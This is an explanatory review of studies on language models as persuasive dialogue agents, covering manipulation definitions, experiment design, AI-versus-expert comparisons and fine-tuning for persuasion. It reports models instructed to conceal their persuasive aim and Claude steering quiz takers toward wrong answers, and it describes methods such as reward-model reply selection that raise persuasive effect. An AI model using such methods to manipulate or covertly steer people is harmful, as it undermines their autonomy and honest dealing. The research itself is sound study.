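# Language models as persuasive dialogue agents: style mirroring, cultural adaptation, topic steering and personas

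## What is a persuasive dialogue agent, and how is its effect measured?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A persuasive dialogue agent is a language model that someone has instructed or trained to use conversation to change what a person, called the target, believes or does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier experiments in which chatbots shifted voting preferences, talked people into and out of conspiracy theories, sold products and raised money.

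One example of a persuasive dialogue agent is a chatbot that a town council puts on its website to argue for turning one lane of the high street into a bus lane. A shopkeeper writes that she will lose the customers who come by car. The chatbot replies with passenger counts from a similar street, concedes that deliveries will get harder, and asks what time of day most of her customers arrive. Ten minutes later, her opinion of the bus lane may have improved, worsened or stayed the same. Researchers want to know how much conversations like this one change people's opinions on average, what in the conversations causes the change, and whether it lasts.

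### How a chatbot comes to take a side

The council's simplest tool is a system prompt, which is standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the conversation starts. It might name the policy, tell the model which side to argue, and set the tone. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a chain of command in which the company that built the model sets rules that nobody further down can override, an organisation such as the council adds its own instructions, and the user's messages rank below both. If the shopkeeper asks for the case against the bus lane and the council has told the model not to make it, the council's instruction should take precedence. She would probably not know about the instruction, because most providers keep system prompts confidential and tell their models not to disclose them.

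A system prompt is also quick to change, because edits take effect without retraining the model. Neumann and colleagues note that the chatbot Grok took on racist personas in July 2025, which its maker, xAI, attributed to unauthorised changes to the system prompt.

In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on chosen examples, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside it) until its replies resemble those examples. The model then keeps the tendency without needing instructions at the start of each conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about 9,000 conversations that had proved highly persuasive in an earlier round. They separately trained a reward model, which scores candidate replies by how much they are expected to persuade. Fine-tuning requires data and technical access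 that a system prompt does not.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

The chatbot might persuade the shopkeeper fairly or unfairly, and researchers use separate terms for the two. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) proposed definitions that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adopted with small changes for experiments at Google DeepMind.

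On this account, persuasion is influence over a belief or action that the target could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is persuasion that exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the target's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that causes a false belief. Coercion is not persuasion, because a serious threat or an irresistible incentive leaves the target no real choice.

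Showing the shopkeeper real passenger counts is rational persuasion. If the chatbot pressures her by saying that every other trader on the street supports the plan and she will be alone in opposing it, it manipulates her, and if the other traders don't support the plan, it also deceives her. Threatening to hold up her delivery permit would be coercion. A chatbot can also manipulate her using only true statements, for instance by playing on guilt. But an appeal to feeling is not always manipulation, since El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good deliberation takes relevant emotions into account.

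El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. They class even sound arguments as manipulation in disguise if the listener cannot follow the technical language.

Akbulut and colleagues write that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. But in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instructed their models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and told participants only afterwards. An agent in such a study could state only true and relevant facts and still not meet the condition for rational persuasion, because it hides its goal. "Persuasion" in the title of an experiment therefore doesn't necessarily mean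 rational persuasion.

The two versions of the definition also differ over intent. The 2024 version defines manipulative outputs by their likely effect on the reader, while the 2026 version describes manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing someone's capacity to reason. The older version has the advantage that a researcher can apply it to a transcript without settling whether a language model does anything deliberately, which is disputed.

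Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm, which are easy to confuse. Process harm is the damage that being manipulated does to a person's autonomy, whatever the result. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the new belief or action. A chatbot that frightens someone into a sensible decision does process harm and perhaps no outcome harm. Outcome harm can also occur without process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI system that persuades someone, by entirely rational means, to eat more healthily, after which the person develops an eating disorder. Researchers can look for process harm by counting manipulative moves in the transcript, but to find outcome harm they have to look at what happens to the person.

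### The standard experiment

Most figures for persuasive effect come from variations on one design. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is a good model of it, with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom, whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It ran in this order:

1. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one political issue on a scale from 0 to 100.
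2. A computer assigned participants at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. Those in the treatment group held a text conversation with a model that had instructions to argue for a set position. They could stop after two exchanges and had to stop after ten. The average was seven exchanges, over about nine minutes.
4. Everyone rated the same statements again.

Control groups vary between studies. Hackenburg and colleagues used one that had no persuasive conversation. In the later contest between AI and expert humans, control participants chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political topic, so that both groups typed to a machine and differed only in whether it tried to persuade them.

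Now put the bus lane through this design. Before the conversation, both groups rate the plan at 40 on average. Afterwards the treatment group stands at 52 and the control group at 42. The treatment group has moved 12 points, but the control group moved 2 points with nobody arguing for the bus lane at all. People rarely give the same number twice, and being asked about a subject may be enough to make them think about it. The persuasive effect is what remains after subtracting that drift:

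(52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 points

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so comparing the final ratings alone (52 − 42) gives the same answer. Researchers usually adjust for the first rating anyway, because this makes the estimate more precise.

Papers often express the result in standard deviations instead. The standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average. If it is 25 points, an effect of 10 points is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 standard deviations. That spread is realistic. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants' attitudes to policies before the conversation averaged 50.06 on a 0–100 scale, with a standard deviation of 25.69. Standardising lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but it makes the result depend on how much people disagreed to begin with. If the standard deviation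 were only 20 points, the same 10-point effect would be 0.5 standard deviations.

The same effect can look small or large depending on the unit used to report it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) includes a survey experiment in which 1,406 people each had a single, open conversation with an AI assistant about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations, which was 0.49 points on the five-point scale participants used, or 21 percentage points when converted into votes in a hypothetical ballot. The last figure is so large presumably because many people were close to the line between support and opposition, so a small change in opinion was enough to change their vote. Likewise, an effect of 10 points on a 0–100 scale does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

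Comparisons between studies should account for what the control group did and who dropped out. In the DeepMind experiments, the control group read one-sided information cards, so the results show what conversation adds to reading rather than the full effect of the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues made a similar comparison alongside their main one, and found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Dropout can bias the results because if people annoyed by the agent leave before the second rating, the agent will look more persuasive than it was. In the 2025 study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. The main results held when the researchers reran the analysis assuming that none of these people had changed their minds.

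The design cannot distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. A ten-point change in the ratings looks the same whether the agent cited accurate passenger counts or invented ones. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy", even though their study is about manipulation.

### What two ratings miss

An average also doesn't show whose ratings changed, and two ratings per person are too few to show when they changed. To track changes during the conversation, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a research platform called PersuasionTrace, described in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They analysed 255 conversations between American participants and OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, such as that social media are making people stupid, from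 0 to 100 at the start and again after each of GPT-5's messages. GPT-5 argued for the claim if the participant's first rating was 50 or below, and against it otherwise.

The researchers sorted participants in 84 of the conversations into two groups by how their ratings changed over time. In the first group, of 44 people, ratings changed by about 4 points on average. In the second, of 40 people, ratings changed by about 44 points; they jumped early, fell part of the way back and then settled. The average across both groups is roughly 23 points, which describes neither group well.

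A before-and-after study of the same people would have reported a medium-sized effect but missed that half of them hardly changed and that the rest partly reverted.

The finding is still provisional. This sorting procedure will divide almost any set of paths into groups, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the division mostly reflects how far people moved overall, so finer differences in timing will need more data. Asking for a rating after every message may also alter the ratings, for example by encouraging people to stick to a number they have just given. Only nine of the 255 conversations were controls, which matters more than usual because the model always argued against the participant's starting position. People who happen to give an extreme first answer tend to give a milder second one, which in this design looks like successful persuasion. A control group can correct for this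 effect, but nine people give only a rough estimate of its size.

Because human participants are slow and expensive, some researchers test persuasive agents on simulated targets, which are language models playing the part of a person. Moore and colleagues tested this method with a deliberately weak persuader that only repeated that the claim was true (or false). With an ordinary language model as the target, the weak persuader came second out of six, ahead of several leading models. It came last when the simulated target had an explicit network of linked beliefs that it updated step by step. An agent's score against a simulated person can therefore depend more on the simulation than on the agent, so effects measured on real people deserve much more weight.

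### Attitudes, actions and lasting change

The shopkeeper's rating of the bus lane is an attitude, and petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that attitudes are a poor predictor of actions, such as writing to the council in support of the lane. The researchers measured the attitudes of 14,779 people in the United Kingdom in the usual way and also gave them the chance to sign a real petition, which required a name and an email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive agent raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, while support for the petition rose by a modest 0.15 standard deviations.

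Of eight strategies, instructing the model to supply facts about the issue had the largest effect on attitudes and the smallest on signing. The two effects had no detectable correlation across the eight strategies, or across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment. However, all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts (between 16.2 and 23.7 points), so a weak relationship among them would be hard to detect.

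A possible explanation is the further finding that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. In the town with the bus lane, the agent might soften the shopkeeper's opposition without getting her to write a letter, and get a letter from a daily bus passenger whose opinion has not changed. A study that measured only ratings would miss the agent's effect on the passenger. Signing a petition also takes little effort, so the results may not apply to decisions that demand more of people.

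To measure lasting change, researchers have to survey the same people again later. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants one month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. At that rate, the 10 points gained for the bus lane would shrink to about 4, which is still not negligible a month after a nine-minute conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for more research on durability under realistic conditions, and notes that ethical concerns make manipulation difficult to test in such settings.

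An action taken at the end of a conversation, such as a signature or a donation, still counts a month later, even if the person's opinion has returned to what it was before.

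## Are current models more persuasive than people?

The control groups in the last section show whether an agent changes minds at all. To choose between a chatbot and a human campaigner, a council needs experiments in which both argue the same case to similar people. These experiments gave mixed results until about 2025. In more recent ones, models were more persuasive than people, even professionals, but so far only in typed conversations.

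### Rough parity in the early studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled early experiments that directly compared how persuasive models and humans are. It covers studies found up to May 2025 and includes seven of them, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. Each comparison is expressed as Hedges' g, the difference in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A positive g means the model was more persuasive.

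The pooled g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. With a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, as in the bus lane example, this equals a half-point lead for the models, with a confidence interval from about one point behind people to two points ahead.

The average was near zero mostly because models were more persuasive than people in some comparisons and less persuasive in others. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. Several used GPT-3, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

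Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, uses this variation to explain why later studies find models more persuasive than people, since those studies test the strongest models of their time in live conversation. He may be right, but the meta-analysis supports him less than he suggests. Model, format and topic each made no statistically significant difference when tested separately. When Hölbling and colleagues put all three into one equation, live conversation did beat single messages, by about half a standard deviation. But GPT-3 models ranked above GPT-4 models in the same equation, the opposite of what we would expect if better models explained the trend. The equation had six terms to estimate from 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise.

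### Paying the humans to persuade

In many early comparisons, the human persuaders had nothing to gain by succeeding, which could have made the models look more persuasive by comparison. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both the quiz takers and the human persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers, while a chat partner argued for one of the choices. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. On about half the questions, picked at random, the partner argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its advice might not be helpful.

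They followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and a human's 59.9% of the time. Claude was also better at making people right and better at making them wrong, as the share of correct answers shows:

| Partner | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

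People followed Claude's advice more often than a human's, by 3.5 percentage points when the advice was right and 10.3 when it was wrong. The gap may be smaller for correct advice partly because people already followed a truthful human 85% of the time, which left little room to do better.

A second model, DeepSeek v3, did less well in a follow-up experiment. Quiz takers followed it 62.6% of the time and followed humans 59.3% of the time, a difference that could be chance, although DeepSeek was clearly better than humans at arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is also weaker than the first experiment's because it reuses the human figures from that experiment.

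Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, by about one point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to around four by the tenth. It shrank mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made no significant difference. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an agent's advantage in a first meeting may not carry over to people who consult it repeatedly and sometimes notice that it is wrong.

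### Against debaters and canvassers

Paying people gives them a reason to try but does not make them good at persuading, so Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the most skilled persuaders they could find for their expert-human experiments. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

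The researchers gave the experts generous conditions. They could win cash bonuses of up to £1,000, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour. The experts could also research the issues in advance, and each debater had about five practice conversations. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their system prompts contained instructions to persuade by providing information, which had been the most effective approach to changing attitudes in the 2025 study of 19 models.

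The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues. The platform matched each target with a persuader as they arrived and did not tell targets whether they were talking to a person. On a 0–100 scale, the models moved people 8.2 points further than laypeople did, 6.0 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. The canvassers moved people 6.9 points relative to the control group, and the models in the same experiment moved them nearly twice as far.

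A few exceptional people could be more persuasive than the models even if the average person is not. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much persuaders varied within each group and found no individual who exceeded the AI average. Differences between debaters were too small to detect.

They then coached debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments in their conversations. The coached debaters still trailed the models by 4.1 points. The coached and uncoached results come from different experiments, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure how much coaching helped.

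Some of the rules may have held the humans back. To keep AI-written text out of their messages, the platform disabled copying and pasting and prevented persuaders from typing until their partner had replied. A real campaigner can paste in prepared answers. The persuaders and their partners were also strangers. A doctor writing to a patient, or a friend writing to a friend, starts with trust that these experts lacked, and Hackenburg and colleagues say the models' lead may not extend to such trusted persuaders. They also did not test speech or face-to-face meetings.

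### Against campaign advertisements

A political campaign is more likely to compare a chatbot with an advertisement than with a champion debater. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. The issues were the American federal minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees.

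On immigration, a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for the policy raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with the models raised it by 20.3 points on average. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an earlier study of a similar advertisement instead. After adjusting for differences between the two samples, they estimated the advertisement's effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the models.

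A conversation in which the chatbot typically writes about 600 words contains much more persuasive material than a short video. The result therefore does not show that the model argues better than the person in the video. It is still useful to a campaign deciding what to pay for, if voters would sit through the conversation.

The second experiment, in November 2025, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, which always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8. The estimates are imprecise enough that the order of the top three could easily change in another study. The gap between Claude and Grok is more certain, particularly on the minimum wage, where the estimates were more precise. The models hardly ever refused the task. The only exception in this experiment was that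 Claude once discussed both sides instead of persuading.

The ranking also depends on the instructions. Chen and colleagues gave half of the chatbots a plain instruction to persuade and the other half the information-based instruction from the 2025 study of 19 models. The effects in percentage points were:

| Model | Plain instruction | Information-based instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
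| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranks first with the plain instruction and last with the other, so a claim that one company's model is more persuasive than another's needs to specify which instructions the models received. This reversal also complicates the expert-human experiments, because all three attitude studies used information-based instructions, and some of the models might have done better with different ones.

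### Speed, length and the number of claims

The models in the expert-human experiments wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models write and reply at the debaters' pace.

Delaying the replies was simple, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, calculated from what it had written so far:

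next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words halfway through, its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words. Averaging 42 words in the remaining conversations would bring its overall average to 51.

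By the end, the slowed-down models averaged 55 words and 92 seconds. Their persuasive effect was 4.2 points lower than the unrestricted models' and level with the coached debaters'. The models' lead in these conversations therefore depended on writing more, and faster, than a person can.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text matters because it contains more facts, or things presented as facts. They used software to extract every fact-checkable claim and check it against the web. Unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation and slowed-down models about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect in a linear fit (R² = 0.89).

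The line uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so it predicts the same gain from 10 to 20 claims as from 20 to 40. If the slowed-down models lost 4.2 points only because they made fewer claims, each doubling would add about 2.6 points. After adjusting for the number of claims, there was no longer a detectable difference between humans and AI.

The experiment also measured rapport, the sense of being understood and getting on well, by asking targets to rate their partner after each conversation. The speed and length limit lowered ratings of how strong the arguments were, and of how much people had learned, by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, so the limit lowered the ratings for information almost twice as much as those for rapport.

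The human results are consistent with this. In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders reported relying less on facts than on stories, the target's values, or open questions and careful listening. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the models were 6.0 points more persuasive. This is some evidence that people can't make up for being slower than models by being warmer. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and they may have turned to listening when a conversation was going badly.

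### Why these correlations do not identify the cause

The researchers controlled the speed and length limit, whereas the humans chose their own approach, and a randomised experiment compared models under the limit with unrestricted ones. This is good evidence that the limit itself reduced persuasion, but the limit changed several things at once. Shorter messages contain fewer claims and leave less room to answer an objection in full, and a slow reply gives the target time to think of another objection.

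The number of claims could predict persuasion this closely (R² = 0.89) even if people were really persuaded by getting a complete answer to every worry they raise, because complete answers are long and full of facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of claims and the number of words in the same calculation, claims were the better predictor. That makes length alone a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out other features that go with having many claims. They also list ways that claims themselves could persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person, or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

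A different problem with the ratings is that people gave them after the conversation, and someone who has just changed their mind has a reason to think the arguments were good. In the fourth experiment, on charitable giving, people rated the AI above the human canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, even though the AI had instructions to use only one of the seven methods the questions covered. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

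Randomly assigned instructions are better evidence, but the results are inconsistent. The information-based instruction nearly halved the persuasive effect of GPT-5, one of the models Chen and colleagues tested. They did not count claims as Hackenburg and colleagues did, so the two findings may be compatible, but they make it hard to assume that more information will reliably make a model more persuasive.

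Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 of their conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable association with attitude change. Urging people to act, for instance by calling their representative, had the strongest positive association, and rebutting the person had the strongest negative one. Chen and colleagues caution that these are only associations, so they don't show that agents should rebut less and urge more. A chatbot has more to rebut when someone keeps disagreeing, and it may suggest calling a representative because the person is already changing their mind.

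In an earlier study, Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than humans did, and that this statistically accounted for part of its lead in the quiz. That explanation does not fit the expert-human experiments, in which the models used fewer of these words than the humans and were still more persuasive.

Part of the cause could also lie with the person being persuaded. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. He told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, although a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who believed their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies had described AI as harder to persuade, so participants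 in the experiments may have seen little point in arguing with it.

This would matter for the speed and length limit. Targets in the expert-human experiments did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model, but a 300-word reply that arrives within a second strongly hints that it's a model. The slowed-down models scored 7.5 points higher on seeming human. If people argue harder with a partner who seems human, some of the 4.2-point drop might come from that rather than from the models making fewer claims. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the number of claims at random while keeping length and speed the same.

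### Donations and signatures

The fourth of the expert-human experiments measured donations instead of opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues chose a cause on which the human side should have been strong, because AppcoUK, the firm that supplied the 18 canvassers, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Targets talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, or had a neutral conversation with an AI, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

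Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave gave more. But people were giving from a small bonus they had only just received, and persuading someone to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account may take different skills.

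The petition experiments, also by Hackenburg and colleagues, had no human persuaders, so they cannot show whether models or people are more persuasive. But they cast doubt on whether a persuader who is better at changing attitudes is also better at getting people to act. In the first experiment, models raised signing by 12.8 percentage points, less than in the second, and also led people to give an extra 4.9% of a cash bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

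In that first experiment, across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the amount people reported learning had a correlation of 0.87 with how far their attitudes moved, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its correlation with signing the petition was −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. Instructing a model to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other persuasive instructions, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others.

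So the feature that best predicts the models' lead over humans in changing attitudes doesn't seem to help them get more signatures, which leaves the donation result without a clear explanation. Claude gave information about what a donation would do, not about the wider issue, and that kind of information may be what gets people to act. But in the second petition experiment, a strategy that used such information did about as well as the others. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that for actions, choosing the right technique may matter less than getting people to have the conversation at all.

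They also reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that the effects of AI were comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and in many cases larger. The studies they reviewed varied widely, and the participants in their own experiments were paid to stay and talk, unlike most people approached by a canvasser.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the expert-human experiments to a new survey. In it, 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments rated the same issues again, typically ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI still led, but by only 1.5 points.

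The donation effect did not appear to last. About four and a half months after the conversation, people received another £1 bonus and the same choice about donating it. Neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

About 14% of the models' effect remained in this study, compared with roughly 40% of GPT-4o's after one month in the 2025 study. The studies used different models and issues, so the two figures don't show how a single effect fades over time. But a campaign that talked to people in January can't count on much of the effect lasting until November.

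The models kept at least as large a share of their initial effect as the humans did. Their effect might have been expected to fade faster, because long messages that arrive at once leave little time for thought, and psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster. The result therefore suggests that the models didn't win this way. The researchers also argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as people telling an experimenter what they think the experimenter wants to hear. However, they did not preregister this follow-up by publishing its plan in advance, which matters because an effect of 1.9 points is small.

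Several conversations might persuade people more than a single one would. The expert-human experiments did not test this, but an eight-week covert experiment that repeatedly exposed people to persuasion found little effect on their political views. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that models have become very persuasive in studies, but thinks it may be harder to turn this into real influence.

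### What "better" means

All of these experiments rank persuaders by how far they move people, but a debate judge might rank them differently. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a debating platform called PERSUASIO that scores the same debates in two ways.

Debates on PERSUASIO follow a formal theory of argument. Software sorts each sentence into a type of move, such as making a claim, asking for a reason or giving one. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Thirteen computer science students and nine set-ups of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium produced 192 debates about government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare. Separately, 3,234 people read pairs of short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker in each.

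The models took the top nine places in the readers' ranking, but a student came first under the formal rules. Readers ranked that student 15th. Their favourite, a version of GPT-4o with access to a store of arguments, came 13th under the formal rules. The two rankings disagreed on the order of about 88 of the 231 pairs of debaters.

Robinson and colleagues' formal ranking does not fully support their conclusion that the models' polish hides weaker reasoning. Under the formal rules, the models lost the complete dominance they had with readers, but they still did better than the students on average. Their mean place was 8th, against 14th for the students, and students took all of the bottom eight places.

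Even that result is uncertain, because only 36 of the debates matched a student with a model. Each model also decided whether it had made the move that lost it the debate. A model made agreeable by training might concede a point it could have defended, and this would count as poor logic in the ranking. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they ran no tests of statistical significance. The readers' ranking has a different limit, because the readers judged other people's debates and nobody measured whether their own opinions changed.

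Still, an agent can change the shopkeeper's mind about the bus lane without having the stronger case, and she may have no way of noticing. In the expert-human experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether targets felt that their partner had made things up (0.05).

The quiz takers were better at protecting themselves. They became more wary of Claude after it argued against an answer they were sure of, but this required them to know the answer already.

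## How does fine-tuning make a model more persuasive?

The models that beat debaters and canvassers were commercial products following written instructions. A developer can also train a model on records of conversations that persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in their 2025 study of 19 models. Training models to copy successful conversations made almost no difference, but having a second model choose each reply made the weaker models clearly more persuasive.

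### Copying conversations and choosing replies

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate successful conversations. One weakness is that it also copies the parts that made no difference to the outcome. Another is that a conversation can succeed simply because the target was easy to persuade.

The other method uses a reward model and leaves the persuader's weights unchanged. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the target only the one with the highest score.

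Suppose the shopkeeper in the bus lane example writes that she will lose customers, and the council's chatbot drafts three replies. The reward model predicts how she would rate the plan after reading each one, from 0 to 100. These scores are invented:

| Candidate reply | Predicted rating |
|---|---|
| Praises the plan in general terms | 41 |
| Says that trade will recover in time | 43 |
| Gives passenger counts from a similar street | 48 |

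The chatbot sends the passenger counts. A draft picked at random would score 44 on average, so choosing the best one gains 4 points if the predictions are right. If the drafts had scored 43, 44 and 45, choosing the best would have gained only 1 point. Selection therefore helps most when a model's replies vary a lot in quality.

### The gains in percentage points

The study consisted of three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. It had 42,357 participants, or 76,977 if people are counted once for each experiment they took part in. They discussed 707 political issues in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, which contained 466,769 fact-checkable claims.

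Hackenburg and colleagues report that training for persuasion raised the persuasive effect by up to 51% and instructions by up to 27%. These percentages have different starting points, so it helps to see them next to the gains in percentage points:

| Change | Effect before | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, smallest open model | 5.9 | 3.0 | 51% |
| Reward model, average of two open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
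| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, two open models | – | 0.3 | not detectable |
| Instruction to provide information | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Ten times more computing in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |

The 51% gain, the largest of several from the reward model, was for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that anyone can download. It looks large partly because this model started from a low base. The average gain for commercial models was about a fifth as big in points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so there is less difference between the replies the reward model ranks.

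Supervised fine-tuning added 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.7. The experiment was large enough to show that any benefit from copying these conversations was less than a point.

The second-best instruction, after the one to provide information, added 1.4 points to the effect of a plain instruction to persuade. Two well-known techniques did worse than the plain instruction. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the target's views before arguing, lowered the effect by 1.5 points, and moral reframing, which ties the argument to the target's moral values, lowered it by 0.8. Human canvassers may well use these techniques better than the models did.

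The researchers tried personalisation through the instructions, fine-tuning and the reward model. The models received each person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in the later experiments also details such as age and political party. No version increased persuasion by as much as a full point, though other studies have found larger effects (see the section on tailoring).

An operator would use several of these methods at once. To estimate the combined effect, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose mix of language model, training, instructions and personalisation was predicted to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who disagreed with the position at the start, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2 points.

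### Bigger models and undisclosed training

Comparing models of different sizes is hard because companies also train them in different ways, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open models the same training on ordinary, non-persuasive conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in the computing used to build a model added 1.8 points to how far it moved people. In the first experiment, the smallest model moved people by 1.2 points and the largest, with 405 billion weights, by 8.7.

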